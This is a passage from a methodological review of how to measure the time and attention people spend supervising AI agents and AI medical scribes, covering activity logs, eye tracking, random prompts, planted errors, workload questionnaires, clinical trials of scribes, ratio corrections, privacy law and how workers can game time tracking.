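The eight minutes include any time she spent looking at the agent. If a recording shows four glances of 15 seconds each, they account for one of the eight minutes. She didn't necessarily spend the other seven thinking about the agent. She may have needed time to find her place after each glance, or put off a difficult message because she expected an interruption. Lost work therefore measures how having an agent in the background affects her other work, which includes more than the attention she gives it.

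Comparing one hour of each kind is weak evidence, because the number of messages a person answers varies from hour to hour. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, the difference between the two hours has a standard deviation of √(30 + 26) ≈ 7.5 messages, nearly twice the loss of four. A researcher would need about 28 hours of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the loss, and the estimate would still have a margin of error of about ±5.5 minutes. The researcher should also choose at random which hours have an agent running, and check the quality of the replies, since the supervisor might keep up her pace by writing worse ones.

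### When does an intention slow people down?

Psychologists have used the same comparison for decades to study prospective memory, or remembering to do something later. *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* describes a laboratory version, developed by Einstein and McDaniel, in which people work on a demanding task while also remembering to act when a certain event occurs. According to *Prospective memory*, people typically respond more slowly or less accurately than when they do the same task with nothing to watch for.

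Psychologists disagree about when this happens. In Guynn's model, people keep the intention active in memory and check their surroundings for the event. These two parts correspond closely to keeping an agent in mind and glancing at it. But *Prior experience with target encounter affects attention allocation and prospective memory performance* describes conditions in which people remember to act without any slowing, such as when the event stands out strongly or is closely related to the task they are already doing. Some researchers conclude that in these cases the event itself brings the intention to mind, so people don't need to monitor for it.

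If this holds for agents, a supervisor might lose no work while waiting for an agent that plays a loud sound when it needs her, but she probably would lose some if she had to notice problems herself. An employer could test this by measuring lost work with and without notifications, although notifications help only with problems the agent detects.

However, *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory* points out that the absence of slowing doesn't prove that nobody was monitoring. Slowing can also have other causes, such as the effort of holding back a habitual response. Lost work is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on monitoring. The hour just after an agent finishes may also be a poor baseline because, according to *Dissociating sub-processes of aftereffects of completed intentions*, an intention can interfere with later tasks even after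 the person has carried it out.

An experiment with AI agents came close to measuring lost work. In *Sidekick* (2026), Chang, Xu and colleagues had 30 people do two-digit arithmetic in eight-minute sessions while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet in the background. In one version, participants could follow the agent through ordinary chat messages. In another, they also had a small text display that stayed visible beside the arithmetic. In the third, the researchers' Sidekick system gave them a display that changed colour when the agent ran into trouble, and a summary of the agent's work when they returned to it.

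Subtracting the average spreadsheet scores from the average totals gives arithmetic scores of about 69 points with chat, 70 with the text display and 64 with Sidekick. The differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that Sidekick didn't disrupt the arithmetic. That conclusion is too strong, because a study of 30 people could easily miss a real loss of five points. The experiment also had no sessions of arithmetic alone, and in the sessions without an agent, participants had to fill in the spreadsheet themselves. The results can therefore be used to compare ways of following an agent, but measuring how much arithmetic people lost by following one at all would have taken one more session per person.

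### Tracking windows and eyes

A simpler approach is to record which window is in front and for how long. Chang and colleagues did this with a script running on the participants' computer. With chat messages only, people switched tasks 13.3 times per session and monitored the agent for an average of 12.8 seconds. A caption describes this average as the time per switch, though the text could be read as giving the total for a session. The caption is more plausible, since a total of 12.8 seconds would leave less than a second per visit. If each switch was a visit to the agent, people spent about 170 seconds monitoring it, or over a third of the session.

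With Sidekick, the same calculation gives about 108 seconds. Neither the number of switches nor the time per switch differed significantly between the versions. But Sidekick's coloured display was designed to make it easy to monitor at a glance. Participants could see it without leaving the arithmetic, so the window record didn't count their glances as monitoring.

Pu and colleagues recorded 119 waits by 16 people who used agents to make videos or small web applications. The median wait was a little over a minute. With the ordinary interface, participants spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs. When they also had a side chat for discussing the task and reviewing the agent's decisions, the share fell to 13%.

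A person who stays on the agent's tab isn't necessarily watching the agent. One participant used a phone instead of switching tabs so that the agent would stay visible. Many of those with the side chat said they paid more attention to it than to the agent's code. Two others left the tab but kept working on the project, asking another agent for ideas for a restaurant name or a logo. A record of tabs would count the person with the phone as present and these two as away. The researchers avoided some of these errors by asking participants to think aloud and interviewing them afterwards, but for privacy reasons they didn't record what anyone did on other tabs.

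An eye tracker can distinguish a glance at the agent from a glance at an email on the same screen. The researcher marks the area of the agent's window and adds up the time the person spends looking at it. In the invented hour, this method would record all four glances even if the supervisor never clicked on the agent.

Eye-tracking studies of AI-written code have mostly examined people working directly on the code. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) summarises one such study, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang and colleagues, 2024). In that study, programmers who knew that an AI model had written the code performed better but reported a higher workload. This suggests that what people know about the code affects how they check it, but it is little help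 in estimating how often they glance at a running agent.

Gaze is also hard to interpret once someone is looking in the right place. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they caught the hidden defect (147) than in tasks where they missed it (167). But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another showed the opposite pattern, with about seven more points per minute in the task where they succeeded. A company that used the first result to score its supervisors' attention might reward the wrong behaviour. Pu and colleagues also interviewed an agent user who said he often missed the end of a run even though he was watching for it.

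### Asking at random moments

Researchers can detect thoughts that have no visible sign by prompting a supervisor at random times to report what she was doing and thinking about just beforehand. The agent should be one of several answer choices, because a question such as "Were you thinking about the agent?" encourages people to say yes. Researchers then estimate background monitoring using only the prompts that arrived while an agent was running and the supervisor was doing something else.

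Suppose 100 prompts meet these conditions and she answers "the agent" 12 times. The agent was then on her mind about 12% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. She may have kept doing other work at those moments, such as typing a routine reply while she wondered about the agent, so the answers don't show that she lost seven minutes of other work per hour.

She may also have been thinking about the agent without supervising it. *Attentional decoupling while pursuing intentions* discusses evidence that information related to unfinished intentions comes to mind especially easily, and considers whether pursuing an intention can involve a form of mind wandering. A supervisor who worries about an agent's database change for the tenth time is paying attention to it without checking anything. The prompts can also cause such thoughts. After a few days of answering questions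 about agents, she may think of her own agent whenever her phone buzzes.

Researchers don't seem to have published a study that uses random prompts with people who supervise agents, but field observation suggests that one would be worthwhile. Ye and Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They were on site two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Ye told Counts in an interview for the university that they also conducted more than 40 interviews. They found that people ran AI systems in the background during meetings or while drafting documents, and sent prompts to AI at lunch or in the evening. Willison (2026) quotes their description of people writing code by hand while AI generated another version.

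Ye was most surprised that people felt differently in the moment than they did overall. People described momentum while they were prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some described feeling busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Survey prompts sent at random times would therefore mostly record momentum, and a weekly questionnaire would mostly record strain.

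The study is good evidence that people use AI in this way and that doing so can wear them out. Because it covers only one company, it can't show how common the pattern is elsewhere. It also can't show how much attention the background work took.

### Planting errors to test attention

A researcher can also test whether a supervisor's attention is effective, without measuring how long it lasts. She plants a mistake in the agent's work and records whether and when the supervisor catches it. A supervisor who catches it while the agent is still running was probably monitoring the agent, while one who catches it later may have found it in an ordinary review.

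In the arithmetic experiment, the agent filled in up to three columns of 16 scores and deliberately introduced two errors after completing each one. Participants averaged 2.5 spreadsheet errors per session with chat, 2.3 with the text display and 1.3 with Sidekick. Sidekick users had about half as many errors as chat users, although an employer who judged oversight by window time alone would have ranked Sidekick last.

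Better background monitoring may explain only part of this improvement, because Sidekick also replayed the agent's actions when people returned, which made ordinary reviewing easier. The researchers did not count the errors people noticed during a run separately from those they found on returning.

The number of errors people catch also depends on what they have to lose. Participants lost 12 points for a wrong score and earned three for a correct one. The researchers chose this penalty after pilot studies in which smaller penalties led people to overlook errors and larger ones discouraged them from using the agent. An employer who wants to know how well people normally monitor agents should therefore plant errors in their everyday work, with no special reward for finding them. Before the work reaches a customer, somebody then has to remove any planted errors that nobody caught.

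The choice of error matters at least as much. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved 8% of the hidden defects in the hardest of the six tasks and 75% in the easiest. The study tested how well people check finished code, not background monitoring, but in both cases a catch rate means little without a description of the errors.

Planting errors too often can also make people more alert. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task that had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks in the two positions were different, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty. If people are briefly more careful after seeing a failure, frequent tests will overstate their usual performance. But rare tests give imprecise results. With 20 planted errors and a catch rate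 of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

### Measuring how demanding it feels

The most common way to measure mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. People rate a task on six dimensions, including mental demand, effort and frustration, shortly after finishing it. Chang and colleagues left out physical demand and found an average workload of 63.8 when people did both tasks themselves. With an agent, the average was 53.0 using chat, 56.5 using the text display and 54.1 using Sidekick.

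These scores can't be converted into minutes. Every session lasted eight minutes, so the drop of about ten points reflects only how the work felt. Five minutes watching an agent edit a live database can be more tiring than half an hour of routine checks. The scores also cover the arithmetic and the supervision together. A researcher would again need sessions of arithmetic alone to work out how much effort background monitoring seemed to take.

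A higher workload isn't necessarily a bad sign. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, people with the side chat rated their mental demand at a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 2.5 without it. They also felt less scattered, with a rating of 3 with the chat and 6 without it. Some of the extra effort went into thinking about the task, which participants welcomed, and some into working out what the system's suggestions meant. A single workload score would combine both kinds of effort.

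Brain recordings have much the same limitation. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), a study using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, reports higher cognitive load with a coding agent than with AI that doesn't act on its own. The difference was largest when people told the agent what they wanted and when they monitored the app. Burelli and colleagues also used EEG and found signs of lower engagement with AI than without it, though only in the first of two tasks. These results are compatible because the first study compared two kinds of AI and the second compared AI with none. Both concern the intensity of mental work, not the time people spent on it.

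### Surveys of strain from supervising AI

Surveys can reach far more people than laboratory studies, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) describes a longitudinal questionnaire study by Vella and Blincoe in which developers generally thought that AI coding assistants helped with cognitive load. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents gave both answers. Both could easily be right, since an agent can take over a lot of easy work and leave its supervisor with a smaller amount of harder work.

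The list of activities included monitoring agents while doing other tasks. Developers who found this more demanding also tended to agree more that agents had reduced their satisfaction with their work, with a moderate correlation of 0.34. Monitoring may have made them dissatisfied, but people who already dislike working with agents may also find every part of it more tiring. The second explanation fits the broader results fairly well, because 90 of the 198 correlations tested between attitudes to work and either demands or agent problems were significant.

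The sample also can't show how common the strain is among developers in general, because the researchers recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey platform and kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly, which was probably sensible.

Search Engine Journal reports that a larger survey, conducted in January 2026 by researchers from the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, covered 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "AI brain fry", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) attributes the condition to excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools.

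The 14% is not an estimate of how many people have been exhausted by supervising AI, because the question also covered using AI. It asked whether people had ever had the experience, so a single episode was enough for a yes. Respondents also had to judge the cause of their own fatigue, and someone who had slept badly and spent the day with three chatbots might blame either the poor sleep or the chatbots.

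Comparing people who do more and less oversight is more relevant. Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*, a summary by a news aggregator, reports that high oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% greater information overload. These percentages don't measure extra time. They also come from a survey taken at one point in time, which can't rule out that people with demanding jobs had more AI systems to oversee. A company could get better evidence by surveying the same people every week as it introduced agents to randomly chosen teams at different times.

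### Why lost work is better than minutes

"Minutes of background monitoring" is not a well-defined quantity. Active time has a start and an end, even if they are hard to observe, because the supervisor is either working on the agent's output or not. But she can keep an agent in mind while doing other work, and this can take a little of her attention or most of it, so no rule can determine how many of the 12 minutes of email in the invented hour to count.

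A researcher can define lost work precisely, but only for a particular task. A supervisor overseeing the same agent might lose eight minutes an hour when answering messages and none when filing receipts, because filing leaves her with attention to spare. She might lose 15 when drafting a contract, because each distraction makes her reread a clause. A study should therefore report the result as "four fewer messages an hour, or eight minutes' worth" and describe the messages. Timed glances can still count as active time, but a researcher shouldn't add them to the eight minutes, which already include them.

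If the supervisor answers messages for 15 hours a week with an agent in the background, losing eight minutes per hour adds up to two hours a week. Her employer would see slower replies and might never connect them to the agent. To find out whether the monitoring is worth two hours a week, the employer could tell a random half of its supervisors to ignore the agent until it finishes, then compare how many planted errors each group catches and how much damage the errors do in the meantime.

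## What happens when several methods measure the same work?

Logs, observers and self-reports all have their own errors, so it makes sense to measure the same work with two of them and compare the results. In the past, researchers seldom did this. In *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses*, Moy, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) reviewed 35 studies of the time clinicians spend on documentation and found only two that combined sources. Twenty-eight studies used logs from health-record software, eight used apps for recording activities and one used video.

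Studies of AI scribes have since produced much more evidence of this kind. An AI scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. Hospitals already log the time clinicians spend in notes, so a trial only needs to add a survey. Most of the time a clinician spends in a note is oversight time if she uses a scribe and writing time if she doesn't.

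### A trial of two scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to a scribe called DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or usual care. The table shows the changes relative to usual care, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
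| Logged time in notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Reported task load (0–400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Reported work exhaustion (0–4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Only Nabla clearly reduced the logged time, but the surveys, if anything, favour DAX. The intervals overlap too much to conclude that one scribe saves time and the other saves effort. Still, physicians in the DAX group reported a lighter load even though their logged time hardly changed. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, calls the fall in task load significant for both scribes, but the trial's interval for Nabla just includes zero.

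Part of the gap between the log and the survey may come from how rarely physicians used the scribes. They used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. The logged averages cover all visits, but physicians answering a survey may be thinking mainly of the visits in which they used the scribe. If Nabla made no difference to visits in which it wasn't used, and the notes it drafted would otherwise have taken an average amount of time, it reduced the time spent on those notes by about 32% (9.5 / 0.295), with a confidence interval of 6% to 58%.

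The physicians also knew whether they had been given a scribe, which could have influenced how they rated their workload. They reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". Less time in notes could therefore mean that the scribe saved them writing or that they skipped some checking, and neither the log nor the surveys show which.

### The Wisconsin trial and two smaller ones

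*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of the scribe Abridge with 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin. All of them eventually received the scribe, but the researchers randomly assigned them to start in one of three waves. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that covers the trial, reports that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day.

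The researchers converted the logged times to an eight-hour working day, which produced some extreme values. For example, someone who spends two hours on notes after a single scheduled hour would appear to spend 16 hours a day on them. When the researchers dropped the top 0.5% of observations, the saving in note time barely changed, at 0.34 hours. But when they dropped the top 3% of observations of work outside working hours, that saving shrank to 0.19 hours and was no longer significant.

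In interviews after the trial, participants described work outside working hours as "rare", which sounds like a much larger change than 0.19 hours (11 minutes). But the researchers interviewed only ten people, all of whom used the scribe for most or nearly all of their visits, and those with little evening work left may have had little before the trial.

The smaller trials add less evidence. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) compared 25 clinicians who were asked to use DAX with 20 who weren't. It used logs but did not survey workload. The seven heaviest users saved 1.4 minutes per visit, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The researchers also formed this group after the fact, so the comparison was no longer randomised.

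Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) ran a crossover trial of two scribes with 160 clinicians at Duke University, and measured burnout and time spent in the record. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, says that burnout and note time both fell in what appears to be the same trial. If every clinician used both scribes in turn, the trial compares the scribes fairly with each other, but it provides only a before-and-after comparison with working unaided.

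### Do clinicians know how much time they saved?

Two group averages can move in the same direction even if individual clinicians have little idea how much time they saved. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) tested this by matching survey answers to logs for individual physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who had chosen to use a scribe. Of the 252 who answered the survey, 86.5% said the scribe reduced their documentation time, but the size of a physician's logged change did not significantly predict their answer.

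*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems (2026)* says that this replicates the mismatch found among software developers, but the two results are quite different. METR's developers thought they had saved time when, on average, they had lost it. At UCSF, average documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour of clinic. The physicians as a group were therefore right about the direction of the change, and their answers were noisy rather than clearly biased.

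The strength of the link between physicians' answers and their logged time is also uncertain. In the researchers' model, a physician whose logged time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly" reduced it, compared with 42.5% for one who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour. That is a weak relationship, but the confidence interval also includes a much stronger one, in which the 20-minute saving more than triples the odds of that answer.

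The survey was also poorly suited to detecting a relationship, because nearly everyone chose one of the two answers, out of five, that meant less time. Ten physicians said that the scribe added to their time. Their logs might have been the most informative, but the researchers left these physicians out of this analysis because there were so few of them.

The survey and the log also measure slightly different things. In the survey, physicians reported how the scribe affected their documentation time, which required estimating how long the work would have taken without it, whereas the log shows how much the time changed between two periods. If a physician's patients became more complicated, she could correctly report that the scribe saved her time even though her logged time had risen.

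Something other than the scribe may well have contributed to the 4.9-minute fall in documentation time per scheduled hour at UCSF. Each additional 10% of visits with the scribe was associated with a reduction of 0.5 minutes. Physicians used it in 58.7% of visits on average, which would account for about 2.9 minutes of the fall. The study had no control group, so the cause of the other two minutes is unclear.

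People also struggle to notice small time savings unrelated to AI. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* examined a reform of US billing rules meant to reduce documentation. Logged time per visit fell by an average of 1.2 minutes, from about 31.6 minutes. As at UCSF, the change in a physician's logged time did not predict the change she perceived.

### Which disagreements are real?

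A log and a survey contradict each other only if they cover the same people, activity and period. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study, seems to show a contradiction. Among 79 clinicians in Hawaii, the share who said they spent eight or more hours a week in the health record outside clinic hours fell from 32% to 8%. But the drop in logged after-hours time, from 27.5 to 23.9 minutes a day, wasn't significant.

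The logged figures cover only the 45 clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes, while the survey covers everyone. The definitions differ too. The log counts "pajama time", which on weekdays means charting before 7 am or after 5:30 pm. A clinician who sees her last patient at three and writes notes until five has worked two hours outside clinic hours, none of which counts as pajama time. Rule and colleagues found that the 22 studies using fixed hours to define after-hours work used seven different periods.

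Still, some of the gap in Hawaii is probably misreporting. Even if every clinician had worked the minimum for the range she chose, the reported average before the pilot would have been 3.4 hours a week, but the logged average for the heavy users comes to 2.3 hours in a five-day week. Harvey and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have misjudged the time. The survey also wasn't anonymous, so clinicians who hoped to keep the scribe had some reason to exaggerate its benefits.

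Other results only seem to contradict each other. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* summarises a study of 99 DAX users in which documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, while after-hours time in the record increased significantly. Both can be true, because a clinician could spend less time on each patient's notes and still work later.

*Ambient scribe in general practice* found something similar using observers instead of logs. The scribe reduced documentation by 42.7 seconds per consultation, but consultations took as long as before. The result also helps to rule out the worrying possibility that the savings in other studies appeared only because clinicians replaced typing with silent reading. The Hawaiian figures come from Epic's Signal platform, which has a five-second idle threshold, so the log would have shown a saving even if clinicians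 had done this. Observers would have seen the reading, so the saving they recorded is unlikely to have this explanation.

Clinicians can feel less burned out for reasons other than saved time, so a fall in burnout isn't evidence that the log missed a saving. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among clinicians at six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a much larger study of 8,581 clinicians at five institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. The logged savings were modest, with adopters spending 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than they would have if their time had changed like everyone else's. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, the study's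 senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, calls savings of this size "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Another plausible reason for the fall in burnout, which the UCSF researchers mention, is that clinicians no longer have to remember the conversation until they can write it down.

Total time in the record fell by only 13.4 minutes in the same study. Some of the time saved on notes may have gone into other work in the record, although the two intervals overlap.

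Studies that use only logs can also seem to disagree because they use different units. The fall of 4.9 minutes per scheduled hour at UCSF equals 39 minutes per eight scheduled hours, more than twice the 16 minutes saved in the five-institution study. The estimate based on how often physicians used the scribe is 23 minutes, which is close to Wisconsin's 22 and not far from the five-institution study's 16.

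The time an AI scribe saves also depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes an emergency-department pilot in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with the AI scribe Abridge, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. But Abridge saved time in Wisconsin, where most practitioners had typed their own notes.

The largest savings may come from unusually favourable conditions. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a 69.1% reduction in documentation time in simulated visits, based on a fall in documentation's share of the visit from 36.3% to 11.2%. The figure is also for visits in which clinicians used the scribe, whereas the UCLA averages include the many visits in which they didn't.

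### AI-drafted replies to patients

Some clinics also use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician must read both the message and the draft before deciding whether to send, edit or discard the draft, so she could spend more time reading even as she types less.

The evidence on drafted replies is thinner than the evidence on scribes. Sucharitrak describes a study in which drafts did not change the time clinicians spent on messages, but the workload and exhaustion they reported fell significantly. The study had no control group. As of mid-2026, the only stronger evidence the review lists on drafted replies is reviews of other studies.

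Total time can stay the same even when the work changes a lot. Suppose a clinician used to spend one minute reading a message and three minutes writing the reply. She now spends one minute reading the message, one and a half reading an AI draft of the reply, and one and a half editing it. The total is still four minutes, but her reading time has more than doubled. She may truthfully report relief because editing is less tiring than writing. A study has to log reading and writing separately to show whether this happens.

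Clinicians also made limited use of the drafts, according to Sucharitrak, which could explain why they saved no time. If reading a draft takes 20 seconds and a usable one saves 80 seconds of writing, a clinician has to use a quarter of the drafts to make up for the time spent reading them all. If she uses a tenth, she loses 12 seconds per message on average.

Sucharitrak also warns that AI may move work from physicians to nurses and assistants. If a nurse starts checking the drafts before the physician sees them, the physician's log and survey will both show an improvement, but their agreement won't show whether the clinic's total oversight time fell.

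### What each method records and misses

| Method | What it records | What it misses | Likely error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction log | Logged actions on every task | Silent reading, conversations, work in other programs | Too low with a short idle threshold, too high with a long one | Low per task, but preparing the data takes skill |
| Observer in the room | Visible activities, including reading and conversations | Thoughts, and work after the observer leaves | Too high if people check more carefully when watched | High, at least one hour of labour per hour observed |
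| Screen recording | On-screen work, in order | Phone calls, paper, and whether a person at a still screen is reading | Either way, depending on the coding rules | High |
| Work sampling by an observer | Shares of time | Length of episodes, and most brief activities | Small if the moments are random and there are enough of them | Moderate |
| Random prompts | Activities and thoughts | Moments when people don't answer | Too low if people ignore prompts during difficult checks | Low per answer, but many interruptions |
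| Report after each task | Total time, off-screen work and reasons | Short episodes | Either way, often because of rounding | About a minute per task |
| Weekly survey | A rough total for the week | How the time was divided | Often too high for small tasks | Very low |
| Workload questionnaire | How demanding the work felt | Minutes | No meaningful conversion into time | Very low |

Combining methods is most useful when they have different weaknesses. A weekly survey adds little to a report after each task, since both depend on the same person's memory. A log and a screen recording work better together, because the log covers all the work and the recording shows some of what happened during gaps in the log. But neither shows a conversation in the corridor, so their agreement doesn't prove that they captured everything.

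### A design that combines logs, recordings and reports

An employer could log every task, record the screen for a random subsample and ask for a short report after each task. The recordings then show how far off the logs are.

Suppose the logs give an average of 18 minutes of active time over all tasks. In the recorded subsample, the average is 17 minutes in the logs and 24 in the recordings. The corrected average is

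18 × 24 / 17 ≈ 25 minutes.

Statisticians call this a ratio estimate. The recorded average of 24 would be a little too low by itself, because the tasks in the subsample happened to be slightly shorter than usual.

The larger benefit is precision. Suppose the employer records 50 tasks, and the recorded times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. With the recordings alone, the margin of error would be about 5.5 minutes either way. With the ratio, the margin depends only on the differences between each recorded time and 24/17 times its logged time. If those differences have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the margin falls to about 3 minutes. Both margins assume that the tasks come from many people.

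The report after each task should take less than a minute. It could ask how long the supervisor worked on the task away from the screen, and what she was doing during the longest gap in the log. If she reports an average of two minutes of off-screen work, the employer can give the result as "25 minutes, plus about two reported minutes off-screen". Keeping the figures separate shows readers which part relies on memory. Averaging the log, the recording and the report would make no sense, because one method may miss reading time while another exaggerates it, and these errors won't necessarily cancel out.

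### When the correction fails

The correction depends on a random subsample. If supervisors can decline to record confidential tasks, and those are the tasks they check most carefully, the ratio will be too low. Relying on volunteers is a common problem in studies that combine methods. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) had editing data from 1,295 clinicians but paired surveys from only 177 who had fully adopted the scribe. Combining the sources is still worthwhile, but a correction based on those 177 might not fit the other clinicians.

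A more serious mistake is to use one ratio for work with and without AI. The following figures are invented.

| Average minutes per task | Log | Recording | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 22 | 1.1 |
| With AI | 12 | 18 | 1.5 |

AI saves 40% of the time according to the logs, but only 18% according to the recordings, because people read silently more when they use AI and the logs miss that reading. Multiplying both logged averages by the same ratio would leave the saving at 40%. Each condition therefore needs its own recordings, and so does any group whose work differs much from the average.

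Multiplying by the ratio also works only if the missing time grows with the logged time. In the earlier example, the logs missed seven minutes per task in the subsample. If they miss about seven minutes on every task, long or short, adding seven is better than multiplying. Both methods give about 25 minutes for the overall average, but for a team whose logs average 36 minutes, multiplying gives 51 minutes and adding gives 43. Plotting recorded time against logged time for each task in the subsample will usually show which method fits better.

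No correction can remove an error in the recordings. If coders mistake lunch breaks for reading, or people check more carefully because they are being recorded, applying the ratio carries that error into the estimate for every task.

Finally, the ratio can go out of date. Afshar and Baumann note that the vendor controls the scribe and can change it without notice, so the version in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. They monitored documentation measures over rolling two-week periods for sudden shifts. If an update makes an agent's answers twice as long, supervisors may read more without typing more, and last month's ratio won't account for the extra reading. Recording a few tasks every month would be safer than recording 50 in the first week.

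### What to decide before collecting data

Researchers should choose the idle threshold before they see any results. Someone who tries several thresholds after the trial can usually find one that makes a new tool look good. Researchers can still test other thresholds if they report all the results.

Overlapping work has to be counted the same way in logs and recordings. Suppose a supervisor divides 20 minutes equally between two agents. If the time is split between the agents in the logs, but coders count it in full for each agent in the recordings, the logs will show 10 minutes per agent and the recordings will show 20. This twofold difference would come entirely from the inconsistent rules, not from work missing from the logs.

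The unit of output needs as much care. If a supervisor spends 25 minutes on each of ten tasks and abandons two of them, she spends about 31 minutes per accepted task (250/8). Leaving out the abandoned tasks would hide 50 minutes of work. A study of AI also has to keep the size of a task constant, because people who split one large request into three small ones can lower the minutes per task without saving any time.

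Researchers studying whole days should also define after-hours work and decide how to adjust for part-time schedules. Dividing total minutes by total scheduled hours is less sensitive to extreme values than averaging each person's daily ratios, because a day with only one scheduled hour then has little effect on the result.

### Privacy and gaming

The combined design has to link each person's logs, recordings and reports, so the records can't be fully anonymous. Replacing names with code numbers helps if someone outside the person's management keeps the list that links the two. Recordings also capture other people's information, such as a patient's file or a customer's bank details. In the Hawaiian pilot, the vendor deleted recordings and transcripts of visits after 30 days. An employer could delete screen recordings once coders have labelled them, but nobody could then recode them. Recording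 a random subsample is also much less intrusive than recording everyone all day.

The law limits what employers may collect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires them to specify why they are collecting personal data and to collect only what that purpose requires. An employer who records supervisors to correct an average therefore shouldn't reuse the recording as evidence in a performance review. New York State requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. The EU AI Act bans most workplace AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which might include a system that scores supervisors' frustration from their faces but not an ordinary log of clicks.

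Even lawful monitoring becomes unreliable if people have a reason to distort it. If an employer sets a minimum time for reviewing AI output, supervisors can leave a file open while they do something else, or click now and then to keep the clock running. If the clock stops after five minutes without input, 12 mouse movements an hour are enough to record a full hour. With METR's ten-minute windows, six short messages would be enough. A five-second threshold is harder to get around by hand, but a simple program can keep the mouse moving all day.

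Supervisors could also open ten files at once and let all the clocks run together. Counting each minute once per person keeps the overlapping time from being counted ten times. A minimum of two minutes per file may produce a suspicious cluster of reviews that last just over two minutes, although some of those will be honest.

A target for speed creates the opposite incentive. Supervisors may check less or read on paper, where the log can't record it. UCSF did not tie use of the scribe to higher billing or productivity, so physicians had little reason to hide any time they saved. But the researchers note that the scribe can pay for itself only if physicians use the saved time for more billable work. If a hospital assigns extra patients to the physicians who save the most time, its physicians will have a reason to take longer over their notes.

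An employer that wants accurate averages should therefore promise in advance not to use individual times for pay or discipline, and give managers only team-level results. If it has to assess individuals, planted errors are a better test than recorded time, because a supervisor can't find them just by leaving a file open. The errors need to vary, or supervisors will learn to look only for the usual ones.
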